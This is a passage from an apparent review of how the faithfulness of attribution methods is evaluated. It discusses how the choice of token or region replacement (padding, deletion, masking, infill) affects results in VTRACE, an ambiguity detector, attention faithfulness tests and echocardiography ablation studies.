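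The attribution-graph method won all 40 of its faithfulness tests. This is good evidence that the result holds across the base attributions, datasets and models in those tests. But every test used end-of-sequence tokens as the replacement, so we can't tell from these results whether the method would also win with deletion or infill.

*Tracing the Evidence* (September 2026) defines an attribution as faithful if removing its top-ranked tokens quickly lowers the likelihood of the response. Its test replaces question tokens with padding and blurs regions of the image. The method it proposes, VTRACE, also uses padding as a replacement when deciding how much total credit the image and the text should get.

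The paper includes results without that step. Removing it raised the score on the deletion test with both images and text, where lower is better, from 0.187 to 0.200, about 7%. VTRACE's average lead over the best competing method was 18%, so shared padding probably explains only part of it. VTRACE also scored best when the test blurred only image regions. The padding step cannot have helped there, because it multiplies every image score by the same number, which leaves their order unchanged.

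Researchers can also use attributions to choose which words to change. *Detect Before You Disambiguate* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) uses them to detect ambiguous questions, such as "When did the team win the championship?". The method makes small changes to a question and treats disagreement among the answers as a sign of ambiguity. It can mask, delete or replace the words with the highest attributions, and in the experiments it replaced three words with synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database.

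Switching between three attribution methods changed the detector's AUROC by only about 0.02. On a set of visual questions, AUROC fell from 0.708 to 0.637 when a language model paraphrased the question instead of swapping in synonyms. This comparison is uneven because a paraphrase can change the whole question. Chen and colleagues also ran a closer comparison, using a version that does not use attributions, where either a fixed program or a language model made the same list of edits. The program did better in all four settings, by 0.013 to 0.040.

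Their explanation is that a language model has to interpret a question to rephrase it, and so settles on one meaning. The program's edits are less fluent. In one of the paper's examples, it turns "Who won the game?" into "Who prevailed the game?". For this purpose, preserving the ambiguity matters more than fluency.

### Averaging over replacements and choosing the target in advance

Using several replacements helps only if researchers report the results for each one separately. In *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2022) tested whether the highest-scoring token pushes the prediction in the direction its score indicates. Raw attention weights, which are always positive, failed this test on 28% to 40% of examples in three datasets. Multiplying the weights by their gradients reduced the failure rate to between 2% and 6%.

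Liu and colleagues used deletion, attention masking and the mask token, but averaged all their results over the three. An average failure rate of 30% could mean 30% with each replacement, or 90% with one and none with the others. The difference between raw attention and the gradient version is large enough that the main conclusion probably holds. Smaller differences between methods could depend on a single replacement.

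Another option is to choose what to remove before looking at any attribution. *Ablation-Corrected Evaluation of Attribution Maps in Echocardiographic Ejection-Fraction Models* (2026) studies models that use ultrasound videos to estimate how much blood the heart pumps with each beat. The researchers removed the region that annotators had marked as the ventricle to test whether the model used it. They could then check separately whether the attribution highlighted that region.

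Removing a chosen region from the input tests whether a model uses it without relying on an attribution's ranking, but the result still depends on how the region is replaced. In one experiment on video clips, researchers filled in the ventricle with material that kept the local image statistics but removed the structure. Even then, removing the ventricle from the two annotated frames and removing it from the whole clip led to opposite conclusions about whether the model used it. Similarly, if a prompt names France twice, replacing one mention may have no effect while replacing both does.
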